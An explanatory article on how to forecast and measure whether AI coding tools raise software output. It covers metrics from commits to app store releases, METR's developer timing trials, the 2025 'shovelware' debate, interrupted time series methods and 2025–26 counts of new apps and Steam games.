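# Forecasting when AI coding will visibly raise software output, and which indicators would show it

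## What would count as a step change in software output?

AI coding tools use large language models to write and edit software. Developers adopted them widely from 2022 onwards, and later tools could carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision. People who forecast AI progress watch software closely, partly because programmers adopted AI early and much of their work leaves a public record. If AI makes programming far more productive, counts of new programs should eventually rise.

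How large the rise looks depends on what one counts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI agents supervised by developers led those developers to change 741 percent more lines of code but to publish only 20 percent more releases (versions for others to use). A forecaster who looked only at lines of code would expect a much larger rise in new software than one who looked only at releases.

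### From a line of code to a user

Suppose a developer is making a phone app that reminds people to water their house plants. She writes lines of code, which are instructions in a programming language, and saves them in files. When she finishes a set of related changes, such as making the reminder go off at the right hour, she records them as a commit, which has a description and can be reversed. A repository stores her commits, along with the project's files. If a friend helps, he works on a separate branch of the code and then submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add his changes to the main version. She can inspect the pull request, send it back or merge it.

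Once the app works well enough, she packages it under a version number, as a release, and puts it in an app store. If the part that works out watering schedules may be useful to other programmers, she can also publish it in a package registry, a public catalogue of reusable code such as PyPI for Python or crates.io for Rust. Finally, someone may download the app and use it.

Much of this happens publicly on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, which has more than 180 million developers and 395 million public repositories. App stores and registries record the later stages.

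| Stage | What an observer can count | Public source |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, files, commits | Changes to public repositories | GitHub's data interface |
| Pull requests | Proposals opened or merged each month | GitHub's search |
| Repositories | New public repositories each month | GitHub's search |
| Packages | New packages and new versions | PyPI, crates.io and other registries |
| Releases and apps | Releases per repository; the month an app first appears | GitHub; Apple, Google and Chrome stores |
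| Use | Ratings, downloads, installs | App stores; Homebrew, which installs software on Macs |

The record omits private repositories, which hold most of the software that companies write for themselves. GH Archive, a public log of events on GitHub, has missing dates and incomplete commit counts, especially after mid-2024, so Demirer and colleagues used it only to find active developers and measured their activity through GitHub's own interface. Apple does not disclose installs, so the number of ratings has to serve as a stand-in.

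Lines of code are also a poor unit because a few enormous changes, such as imported or generated files, can outweigh all the rest. Developers about to adopt a coding agent averaged roughly 26,000 changed lines a week, more than anyone could type. The median in the various groups of adopters was between about 1,000 and 1,600. The same developers averaged about six commits a week and fewer than one release every two weeks.

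### Capability, coding activity, software output and use

People discussing AI and software easily confuse four things: capability, coding activity, software output and use. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it that way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Coding activity is the work that repositories record while someone is writing software, such as lines of code, commits and pull requests. Software output is the new apps, packages and versions that developers make available to users. Use is what people then do with that software. A new repository is hard to classify as activity or output because it may contain a finished program or only a brief experiment.

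Each of these can change without the others changing. A model may gain a skill that no developer has tried yet. A developer may make twice as many commits to a project that she later abandons. New apps may reach a store but get no users, which is roughly what happened on Apple's store in 2025 and 2026. Use can also grow without any public output, such as when a department has an agent write an unpublished tool for its own staff.

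People hope to forecast with this chain because its steps happen in order. A leading indicator moves before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. In economics, surveys are the most popular source of leading indicators, according to the UK's statistics office (ONS, 2020); asking managers about their order books and production plans has proved especially useful. For software, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) includes agent capability, the cost of building and the creation of public software among the early indicators. Installs, spending, vendors' revenue and survey answers about replacing vendors come late.

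Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the outcome being forecast. The number of new apps, for example, lags commits but leads app use. An indicator that moves earlier is not necessarily a good predictor. Factory orders help predict production because customers have asked for the goods and the factory intends to make them, whereas a commit doesn't oblige anyone to release software. Malo and colleagues make the same point about their own indicators. They note that a gap between early and late measures could precede a shift in the market, or it could persist because maintenance, security and trust keep customers where they are. Using commits to predict releases would be justified only if releases had repeatedly risen after commits did.

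### Three generations of coding tools

AI coding tools arrived in stages, and different tools help with different parts of the chain. Autocomplete came first. In June 2022, GitHub launched Copilot as a tool that suggested code as developers typed, leaving them to accept or reject each suggestion. Autocomplete speeds up writing code but leaves every later stage to people. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many developers also copied code to and from chatbots, which is hard to measure because it leaves no distinctive trace on GitHub.

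Coding agents that a developer supervises in real time came into wide use in early 2025. That February, GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. These agents search a project's code, write and edit multiple files, run the tests and revise their own work while the developer watches and approves the changes. They can also help prepare commits and pull requests.

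Agents that work unattended followed in mid-2025. On 19 May GitHub introduced one that works on an assigned task on a remote machine and submits a pull request. OpenAI's Codex appeared the same month, and its adoption jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave it internet access. GitHub's agent spread later, in late summer and autumn. The agents in Demirer and colleagues' study did not publish releases, so a person still had to decide that the software was ready.

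The line between supervised and unattended work has since blurred, because Claude Code and Codex can both run either way. "The arrival of AI coding" has at least three dates, which matters when reading the indicators. The tools also kept improving after launch. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off during mid-2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, that November.

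### Jumps, slopes and ordinary growth

Most counts of software were already rising before AI coding tools arrived. A series in steady exponential growth rises by the same percentage every year, so it adds more each year and curves upward on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, the same series is a straight line. A record month is therefore not evidence of a change, because a series growing steadily at 10 percent a year keeps setting records.

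A step change is a rapid rise to a level well above the earlier trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate, which may begin without a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of long technological trends, includes an example of both. Book production in Western Europe jumped after the invention of the printing press, and its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

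An invented example shows how the two differ in monthly data. An app store receives 1,000 new apps a month, and that number is growing by 10 percent a year. In one case, the monthly count jumps by 50 percent in a single month and then keeps growing at 10 percent a year. In the other, the count doesn't jump, but from that month it grows at 50 percent a year.

| Months after the change | Old trend | One-off jump | Faster growth | Jump: rise on a year earlier | Faster growth: rise on a year earlier |
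|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 65% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1,107 | 65% | 19% |
| 6 | 1,049 | 1,573 | 1,225 | 65% | 28% |
| 12 | 1,100 | 1,650 | 1,500 | 10% | 50% |
| 18 | 1,154 | 1,731 | 1,837 | 10% | 50% |
| 24 | 1,210 | 1,815 | 2,250 | 10% | 50% |

With perfectly smooth data, an observer could tell a jump from faster growth within a month or two, but real counts fluctuate. If chance moves each month's figure by up to 10 percent either way, the jump still shows at once, while faster growth takes about four months to lift the count clear of the noise. By then the count is 11 percent above the old trend, which a small jump could also explain. By the eighth month the gap has widened to 23 percent, and a small jump no longer explains it. Recognising a fairly dramatic change in growth therefore takes about eight months, and a gentler one would take longer.

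News reports tend to quote the rise from the same month a year earlier, but one such figure cannot show whether output jumped once or began growing faster. Six months after the change, the jump gives a reading of 65 percent. A series with no jump, whose yearly growth had gone from 10 to about 148 percent, would give the same reading in that month. Quenneville and Findley (2012) explain in *The Timing and Magnitude Relationships Between Month-to-Month Changes* that the difference from a year earlier is the sum of the last twelve monthly differences. One big change and eleven small ones can therefore add up to the same total as twelve medium-sized ones.

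The yearly comparison is also late, by about five and a half months in their analysis. Seasonally adjusted sales at Canadian car dealers began to recover in January 2009, but the yearly rate stayed negative through September. The IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* puts the average delay in spotting a turning point at around half a year, and at about three-quarters of a year for year-to-date totals. In month 12 of the example, the reading for the jump drops from 65 to 10 percent only because last year's figure now includes the jump, but a reader might mistake this for a collapse in growth.

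A better method estimates level and slope separately. Public health researchers do this when a policy begins on a known date, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set it out using Italy's smoking ban of January 2005 and monthly hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events. The model, in the form that Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected in 2020, is

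Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome, T is time, T₀ is the date of the change, and Xₜ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The coefficient β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is the jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. For a count that grows by percentages, Y should be its logarithm. With time in years, the one-off jump in the example then has β₂ = 0.41 and β₃ = 0, and the faster growth has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 0.31.

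Whether a jump counts as a step change depends on the past trend chosen for comparison. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the trend it arrives, and counts anything above ten years as substantial. The 50 percent jump in the example equals about four years of growth at 10 percent a year, but it would equal about 41 years if the store had been growing at 1 percent. The shape of the trend matters too. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven substantial jumps between 1637 and 1876 when measured against the usual straight or exponential trends, but none against a steeper curve that also fits the data.

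The smoking ban was a convenient case because it had one start date and the researchers had reason to expect a quick effect. They advise choosing the expected shape before looking at the outcome, since anyone who tries enough shapes will find one that fits by chance. With coding tools, it makes sense to expect a gradual change, because developers adopted them over many months and the models behind them kept improving. But the faster growth may not last. If growth in the example ran at 50 percent for about sixteen months and then fell back to 10 percent, the count would end up where the one-off jump would have put it. A slow step and a lasting change in slope therefore look the same until enough time has passed to see whether growth slows.

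Malo and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to counts of new packages on crates.io, Rust's package registry, with a break in February 2025. They included only packages that later had more than one version. At the break, the level fell by 27 log points (a log point is close to one percent when changes are small), while the slope rose by 120 log points a year. Growth on the registry therefore sped up, but without an upward jump at the chosen date. The date is less certain. When they tried each month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the break, the last one fit best.

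## What did the lack of new software in 2025 show about AI coding?

During 2025 some programmers said that AI had made them five or ten times as productive. Sceptics answered with an argument about what those programmers should have been releasing:

1. If many developers had become five or ten times as productive, the amount of new software would have multiplied.
2. The amount of new software had not multiplied.
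3. So many developers had not become five or ten times as productive.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must claim either that the new software existed somewhere the sceptics had not looked or that large gains need not lead to much new software. Both replies were common.

The conclusion is about how much software developers produce, whereas some of the best-known claims of the time were about how much of the code AI would write. According to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In April, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI might do half the development on one project within a year. Both predictions could come true without more software being released, if developers used AI to write the code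 but released only as much as before.

### Looking for the missing software

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made the argument in March 2025, when coding assistants had been around for about two years. Ruthenis allowed that a few people with a talent for the tools might be working ten times as fast, but reasoned that they should then have produced visible results. Ruthenis therefore asked readers to name projects that would not exist without the tools, or that had appeared suspiciously quickly.

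Ruthenis ruled out several kinds of answer in advance. More lines of code might only mean more bloated code, and layoffs might only mean that hiring was returning to pre-pandemic levels. Toy programs and products that merely gave people access to a language model didn't count either. Ruthenis had also used an AI research tool to look for examples, and thought only one of them qualified, a reworking of old code in the business language COBOL. Even the AI companies' chat products seemed short of features, although their staff presumably knew how to use the tools.

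Ruthenis then offered an explanation, calling it a conspiracy theory and only half believing it. In this account, programmers spend the hours they save by generating code on untangling it later. Some let a model build a large program until it becomes too complicated for the model to handle, and then have to start again. They feel faster because it is impressive to ask for something in plain English and get nearly working code straight away. Ruthenis guessed that the overall gain was 10 to 30 percent and would stay about there until AI companies built systems that could work well on long tasks.

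Six months later, in *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) applied a less demanding test that included low-quality software. Shovelware is software that people churn out in bulk without caring much about quality. Mike Judge, a programmer with 25 years' experience, argued that if AI made programming so easy, there should be a flood of bad apps as well as good ones, including 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam, the online shop for computer games. Ruthenis might have found no important new projects because good ideas are rare, but a lack of Tetris clones is harder to explain that way because they don't need good ideas.

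Judge plotted new iPhone and Android apps, new Steam games, domain name registrations and new public GitHub repositories. He called the charts "flat at best" and said a reader could not tell from them when AI coding had become common. He concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

Five days after Judge's post, Searls (2025) pointed out in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of the data in the charts stopped around March or April 2025. The app store charts were stock images from a commercial statistics service. A programmer who tried to check them found much lower figures for Android elsewhere, and another provider's data showed the number of new apps rising on both stores from about March 2025. For phone apps, the second premise may already have been out of date when Judge published.

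Paf (2025), in *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam*, raised a different doubt: Steam already has so many poor games that people might not notice more. Someone browsing the shop might miss them, but a monthly count would show the increase if it were large enough to stand out from the usual variation.

### Timing developers at work

Judge was an early, keen user of AI coding tools. He changed his mind after reading about a trial by METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and collected 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers still believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

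METR's trial mattered because most of the evidence for huge gains came from developers' descriptions of their own work, and the trial found a group of experts who were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. It did not show that AI slows everyone down, since its participants knew their projects well and a newcomer has more to gain from help. One former chief technology officer, who had lost the patience to program by hand, put his own gain at "infinity times" because he would not have been programming at all without Claude Code.

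Judge ran a smaller version of METR's trial on himself. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, then tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished. He made the estimate first because knowing the result of the toss could have biased it. After six weeks, the median task with AI was 21 percent slower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he estimated that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was helping or hurting. He did think he could rule out a doubling of his speed, because an effect that large would have shown up already. That is a reasonable conclusion for one programmer using the tools of mid-2025. His figure was too uncertain for its closeness to METR's 19 percent to mean much.

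METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. METR (2026) described the data as an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. The last column below converts its estimates into the number of tasks a developer would finish with AI in the time one task takes without it.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Tasks finished in the time of one |
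|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial was therefore likely to miss tenfold gains like this one.

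Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, so they could not easily say how long either had taken. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed with and without AI, which completion times do not measure.

METR thought that the estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers in early 2026 were likely getting more from AI than a year before, although it called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. At the most favourable end of the interval for returning developers, tasks took 38 percent less time with AI, which means finishing about 1.6 tasks in the time of one, far below a fivefold or tenfold gain. But the trial lost many of the keenest users and the most suitable tasks, so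 its data can't show whether some people were gaining that much.

METR considered several new designs. It could assign everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from choosing which work to submit. It could also have each developer use AI for every task or for none, but even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. METR also considered a short, intense experiment with better pay.

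### How many adopters would it take?

Suppose a firm has 1,000 developers who each produce one unit of software a year. Ten of them start using AI and become ten times as productive. They now produce 100 units and the other 990 developers still produce 990, so the firm's output rises 9 percent to 1,090. An outsider looking at the firm's releases might attribute that increase to a good year, even though AI has transformed how ten of its developers work.

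The general rule is

rise in total output = a × (g − 1)

where a is the share of all output that the adopters produced before they had AI, and g is the number by which they multiply their own releases. In the example a is 0.01 and g is 10, which gives 0.09. Share of output can differ from share of staff. If those ten people had each been producing twice as much as a colleague, they would have accounted for about 2 percent of output, and the total would have risen by about 18 percent.

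We can also use the rule in reverse to find the largest gain consistent with a flat chart. Judge's charts were noisy, so we assume that 20 percent is the smallest rise he would have noticed.

| Adopters multiply their releases by | Share of output at which the total rises by 20% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 80% |

Some of the claims that Judge was answering fail this test badly. *Where's the shovelware?* cites 14 percent of developers reporting a tenfold improvement. If those developers had been producing 14 percent of all software, and the improvement had reached their releases, the total would have risen by 126 percent. Noise could not plausibly hide a rise that large in five different series. The post also mentions Google's claim of a 25 percent gain in speed, which is much harder to rule out, because the total would rise by 20 percent only if developers with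 that gain had been producing four-fifths of all software.

The missing software was good evidence against large gains across the whole field by early 2025, but poor evidence against large gains for a few people. One developer in a hundred could have been shipping ten times as much as before without Judge being able to see it in the flat total.

The rule holds only if g is the gain in releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in writing code can be far larger. If the ten people in the example wrote code ten times as fast but released only 20 percent more, the firm's releases would rise by 0.2 percent.

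### Where the gains could have gone

Many developers who answered Ruthenis said that AI made them enormously faster at some things and was useless for others. It was good at short scripts, tests, and first attempts in an unfamiliar language, but poor at changing a large existing program. If a developer spends 30 percent of her time on work that AI speeds up tenfold, her old workload now takes 73 percent of the time, so she can do only about 37 percent more in a year. She may truthfully say that AI made her ten times as fast, meaning at those tasks, but others may think she means her whole job.

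Even that smaller gain may not go into extra programs. One developer spent about a tenth of his job making mock-ups of screens to show to colleagues, and found that AI made this about five times as fast. That could have saved him 8 percent of his working time, but he kept spending about as long on mock-ups as before. He made them more detailed and went through more versions, which he thought led to better products. A count of new apps does not measure any such improvement, or new features in existing apps.

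Other people were writing programs they never published. One programmer said his output had risen manyfold, but that all of it was internal tools, many written for one job and then thrown away. Another described a flight school that had its own small program for managing aircraft rentals because the commercial one could not handle local tax rules. If firms replace commercial products with their own tools, the number of published programs could even fall while the total amount of software rises.

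Private software is a convenient explanation because it would account for any lack of public software, whatever the cause. But if firms are using AI to build their own tools, the outside contractors who used to build such tools should be among the first to lose work, which people can check. Private software also doesn't explain the missing Tetris clones very well, since hobbyists who make games usually want other people to play them.

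Delay better explains Judge's charts in particular. Much of his data ended just as coding agents were becoming useful, which Searls dated to about four months before Judge's post. A developer who started using an agent in May and spent six months on a game would have released it in November, two months after Judge published. Adoption was also slow. Searls had spoken to a manager whose team had an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, but none of its developers had used the account in August.

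Slow adoption also spreads a large gain over several years, so output rises gradually. One commenter replying to Ruthenis imagined a threefold gain in productivity that took five years to spread. That is about 25 percent a year, which is a lot, but still less than the 50 percent annual growth that took about eight months to recognise in the earlier app-store example.

Searls also thought that a flood of shovelware was beside the point, arguing that one developer finishing one project sooner than would otherwise have been possible is enough to prove that AI tools can do something new. He had just built a small piece of shovelware over about two days, with perhaps three hours at the computer, and thought it would have taken him weeks by hand. METR had found this kind of personal estimate unreliable, but its developers were wrong by tens of percent, and Searls would have to be wrong by a factor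 of ten or more for his gain to vanish. His example is decent evidence of what AI tools can do, but little evidence of how much software developers in general were releasing, which is what Judge had asked.

### The software that came later

*The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026) returns to Judge's question, which Santo had found compelling in September. By February, Pete Goldsmith had counted posts on Show HN, the section of the Hacker News forum where people present things they have made, and found that the monthly number had more than doubled in a year. Santo suggested that the increase took time because the tools had needed to improve, developers are bad at finishing things, and they had only just started. However, people may have become keener to show off their projects without making more of them.

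Measures of software output did not all pick up at the same time. Releases on Apple's App Store were on pace in 2026 to pass their 2016 peak, according to MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026), but a chart of new Python packages in *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) shows no obvious change in trend after ChatGPT appeared.

By October 2026, Goedecke (2026) had given a fuller answer in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*. He compared 2022–24 with 2025–26 across about twenty places where people publish apps, games, plugins and the like, and found two to twenty times as much new software, depending on the place. About twice as many projects had become modestly successful, but the number of huge successes had shown no real growth. Judge's flood of new software had arrived, but the important new projects that Ruthenis wanted to see were still hard to find.

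Judge could not have learned this from his charts, which mostly reflected what people had done with autocomplete and chatbots. To extend the flat lines into 2026, he would have had to assume that the tools would stay much the same. His advice to developers that they were not falling behind by sticking with what they knew relied on that assumption more than his evidence justified.

Ruthenis expected the guess of 10 to 30 percent to hold only until AI could work well on long tasks, which Ruthenis thought would not happen until AI matched people generally. Readers who accepted that condition in March 2025 had a reason to track how long a task the newest models could complete, without waiting for app counts to change.

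## What do counts of new apps show, and are the apps used?

Much of Judge's data stopped just as the number of new apps on Apple's App Store was starting to climb after years of low numbers. Sensor Tower, which estimates app store activity, found that new apps fell from a record 890,000 in 2016 to a low of about 420,000 in 2022 (TechSpot, 2026). The Information reported a 48 percent fall between 2016 and 2024, which is correct but leaves out a slow recovery after 2022 that began well before coding agents.

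The fast growth came later. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Sensor Tower counted nearly 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026. The 2024 figure below is calculated from the 30 percent rise in 2025.

| Period | New apps on Apple's store | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | |
| 2022 | 420,000 | |
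| 2024 | about 460,000 | |
| 2025 | nearly 600,000 | up 30% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | up 84% |
| January to June 2026 | about 560,000 | roughly doubled |

If the half-year total doubled, the first half of 2025 had about 280,000 new apps, which leaves about 320,000 for the second half. The count therefore rose about 14 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second, then 75 percent in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the store will add more than a million apps in 2026.

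Year-over-year growth in new apps rose from 30 percent for 2025 to 84 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and more than 100 percent in the second. A single jump in the number of new apps would have kept that rate the same for twelve months, so either growth sped up or several jumps followed one another. Quarterly totals can't distinguish between the two. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) dates the surge to the end of 2025, around the release of Opus 4.5. Claude Code's effect on commits also rose sharply after that release.

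### Submitted, approved or listed?

Apple's reviewers approve or reject each app a developer submits, and approved apps then appear in the store. Sensor Tower's totals estimate how many new apps appear in the store, but news reports often call them submissions. For example, Mehrotra (2026) wrote in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* that submissions had doubled.

AppleInsider reported that 235,800 apps were submitted in the first quarter of 2026, and in the same article that Apple had been processing more than 200,000 submissions a week. Over a 13-week quarter, that weekly rate comes to at least 2.6 million submissions, or eleven times as many. Apple also reviews updates to existing apps and resubmissions of rejected apps, which probably explains most of the gap.

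Apple gave a similar figure at its developer conference in June 2026, saying that developers were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). New apps were appearing in the store at about 129 an hour in the first half of the year, so treating Apple's figure as a count of new apps would overstate the number by a factor of about eight.

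Neither AppleInsider nor TechSpot gives the number of apps Apple approves. AppleInsider reports that Apple processes 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours, which describes how quickly Apple decides. TechSpot reports that Apple approves 90 percent of apps within that time, which a reader could easily take to mean that nine in ten apps are accepted. If Apple has become stricter as submissions have grown, the count of new listings understates the increase in apps that developers finish.

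### Other stores and other trackers

Demirer and colleagues compared Apple's store with three others, using a third tracker, SimilarWeb, for phone apps. SimilarWeb copies the store catalogues every week, and the researchers dated each app by the first copy it appeared in. Simply sorting today's catalogue by release date would miss every app that a store has since removed, making earlier years look emptier than they were and the recent rise look bigger.

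| Store | New products a month, earlier | New products a month, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 from 2023 to early 2025 | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | over 120,000 in mid-2020, 42,000 in January 2025 | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 in 2023 | about 13,000 |

On Apple's store, growth in new apps sped up during 2025 and again in 2026. Google Play's count stopped falling and then recovered modestly, to half its 2020 level. This recovery is smaller than Apple's doubling, but it followed a long decline. If Google Play's count had kept shrinking at its average rate since 2020, it would have been about 31,000 new apps a month by spring 2026. The actual figure was about twice that. This comparison tends to overstate the recovery, because a falling count has to level off eventually. Google also removes far more apps than the other stores do, which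 makes its count harder to interpret.

The number of new Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, started rising in 2024. Coding agents can't have caused that rise. Demirer and colleagues suggest that extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have already increased their number. If so, when the tools improve, new releases may increase first on sites where people publish small programs, which would make those sites useful to forecasters. However, one store is little evidence for a general rule.

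SourceForge, an old site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. The researchers think its developers use AI less, but they didn't measure this. Someone writing a first program in 2026 also has little reason to choose SourceForge. The researchers took their list of projects from the site's current directory, which leaves out deleted projects and so would tend to exaggerate recent growth. This makes the lack of acceleration fairly convincing.

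Comparing stores also helps separate the effect of AI from that of store policy. A change in Apple's rules might explain a rise on Apple's store, but it would not bring more extensions to Chrome. Google runs the other two growing stores, so they are not fully independent, but a shared cause such as better coding tools fits the three series better than three unrelated policy changes.

Appfigures, a competitor of Sensor Tower, reported a smaller rise in app releases for the first quarter of 2026, 60 percent against Sensor Tower's 84 percent. MacStories, which cites the lower figure, recommends treating all such firms' reports very skeptically. But the two firms may have counted different things. MacStories describes the 60 percent only as a rise in "app releases", which could include Google Play. Apple's and Google's stores were receiving about the same number of new apps in early 2025, so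 rises of 84 percent on Apple's and 36 percent on Google's would average 60 percent, and Google Play's recovery was about 36 percent.

The trackers' counts for Apple's store alone are close. Sensor Tower's totals imply about 79,000 new apps a month in the first quarter of 2026 and 108,000 in the second, and SimilarWeb's catalogues show about 100,000 in April. The direction and rough size of the rise are the same in both firms' data, but the tracker and stores need to be specified for any forecast that depends on whether growth was 60 or 84 percent.

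### A late jump on Steam

For a long time, Steam's count of new games did not show Judge's 10,000 Tetris clones. SteamDB, an independent site that tracks Steam, counted 18,409 new games in 2024, 21,170 in 2025 and 29,554 in 2026 up to about 1 December, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. Many of the 2026 games were released in the autumn. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) gives SteamDB's monthly figures and its 2016 total of 4,645 games.

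The number of new games grew by an average of about 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2024. The last column below extends that rate from 2024 onward.

| Period | New games a month | At the 2016–24 growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,764 | 1,820 |
| January to August 2026 | 2,206 | 2,100 |
| September 2026 | 2,887 | 2,240 |
| October 2026 | 3,765 | 2,280 |
| November 2026 | 5,253 | 2,310 |

The count of new releases on Steam stayed close to its old trend until August 2026, a year and a half after agents came into wide use. By November it was more than twice the trend, a level it would have taken almost five more years to reach at the old growth rate. This is the clearest candidate for a step change among the stores, but some of the rise could be seasonal, and three months of data are too few to tell whether the count will settle at a new level, keep climbing or drop back.

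The earlier trend was uneven too. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which uses a separate database, shows releases rising about 35 percent in 2024, before agents were common. That is more than double the growth SteamDB shows for 2025.

GaugeDB lists 19,401 games for 2025, fewer than SteamDB, but 30,780 for 2026 so far, more than SteamDB. The unfinished year is already 40 percent above the whole of 2025 by SteamDB's count and 59 percent above it by GaugeDB's. GaugeDB's yearly figures omit adult-only games and games that no longer have a public store page. Older years have had more time to lose games, so this is probably the same problem that led Demirer and colleagues to use weekly copies of the catalogue. GaugeDB's figure for 2026 may also cover a few more days.

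#### What an AI label covers

Steam seems to be the only store where readers can distinguish AI's contribution to new releases. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has asked developers to disclose AI-generated content. The share of new games with a disclosure rose from 1.7 percent that month to 49.9 percent in October 2026, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026), and to 53 percent in November.

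But the label covers what players see or hear, and Valve does not ask about tools that developers use behind the scenes. Art is the most common use that developers disclose, according to *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026). A hand-coded game with one generated background picture needs a label, while a game coded entirely by an agent does not if a person made the art, text and sound. Developers also fill in the form themselves and can add a disclosure after release, so some of the growth may come from more of them complying with the rule.

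GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports on a study of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026, which attributed 60 to 90 percent of the growth in monthly releases to games that disclose AI use. *Steam上萬款作品數據！AI遊戲數量暴增 真正賺錢仍是極少數* (楊, 2026) gives the underlying numbers: monthly releases without an AI disclosure rose from about 1,030 to 1,320, and those with one rose from 13 to 530. Games with a disclosure therefore account for 64 percent of the increase between those two points.

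Steam's total stayed near its old trend for that whole period, so AI may not have added those games to the total. Many of the developers may have started using AI for the pictures in games they would have released anyway. Alternatively, growth might have stalled without AI. The labels don't show which of these happened.

The labels don't explain the autumn jump either. About 2,460 of November's games carried no label, compared with roughly 1,900 in October and an average of 1,370 a month in 2025, so the jump extended well beyond games labeled as using AI art. Coding agents could explain the rise in unlabeled games, but so could developers who used AI art without disclosing it.

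### What else changes the counts

Apple's and Google's totals don't record who made an app or how. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to "vibe coding" by people with little or no coding experience, who describe what they want to tools such as Replit and Bolt.new and let the AI write the program. MacStories saw newcomers too, but also experienced developers releasing new apps more often. Sensor Tower's figures can't show which group contributed more to the surge.

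Whether new apps come from established developers or newcomers matters a great deal for judging productivity. The earlier rule for the effect of AI adopters on total output was based on a fixed group of developers. Suppose established developers release 40,000 apps a month and AI makes no difference to them. If AI enables 40,000 people who have never programmed to release one app each that month, the total doubles. AI would have raised software output, but the higher total would not show whether a professional now works twice as fast.

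AI-generated clones of established apps, which users have complained about, also raise the total, and each counts as much as an original program. Other apps may exist because AI is popular. Revenue from generative AI apps rose 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). That growth gives developers a reason to build more generative AI apps even if coding has not become easier. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of AI's popularity from the effect of easier coding.

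App store reviews can hold down the count of new apps. Apple has given its human reviewers AI tools and says the average review takes a day and a half, although developers have complained of longer waits. Valve's reviews take 12 days (Popa, 2026, *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days*). Gamereactor's *Valve cancels February 2027 Steam Next Fest, citing submission surge* (2026) reports that Valve cancelled the event, a showcase of game demos, on 30 November 2026 because a substantial increase in games had strained its reviewers. New developers were also waiting longer to open accounts.

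Because of this queue, the number of games released in a month depends partly on how fast Valve reviews them. November's record may understate how many games developers had ready. If Valve hires reviewers in the spring and clears the backlog, releases could jump again even if developers aren't making more games.

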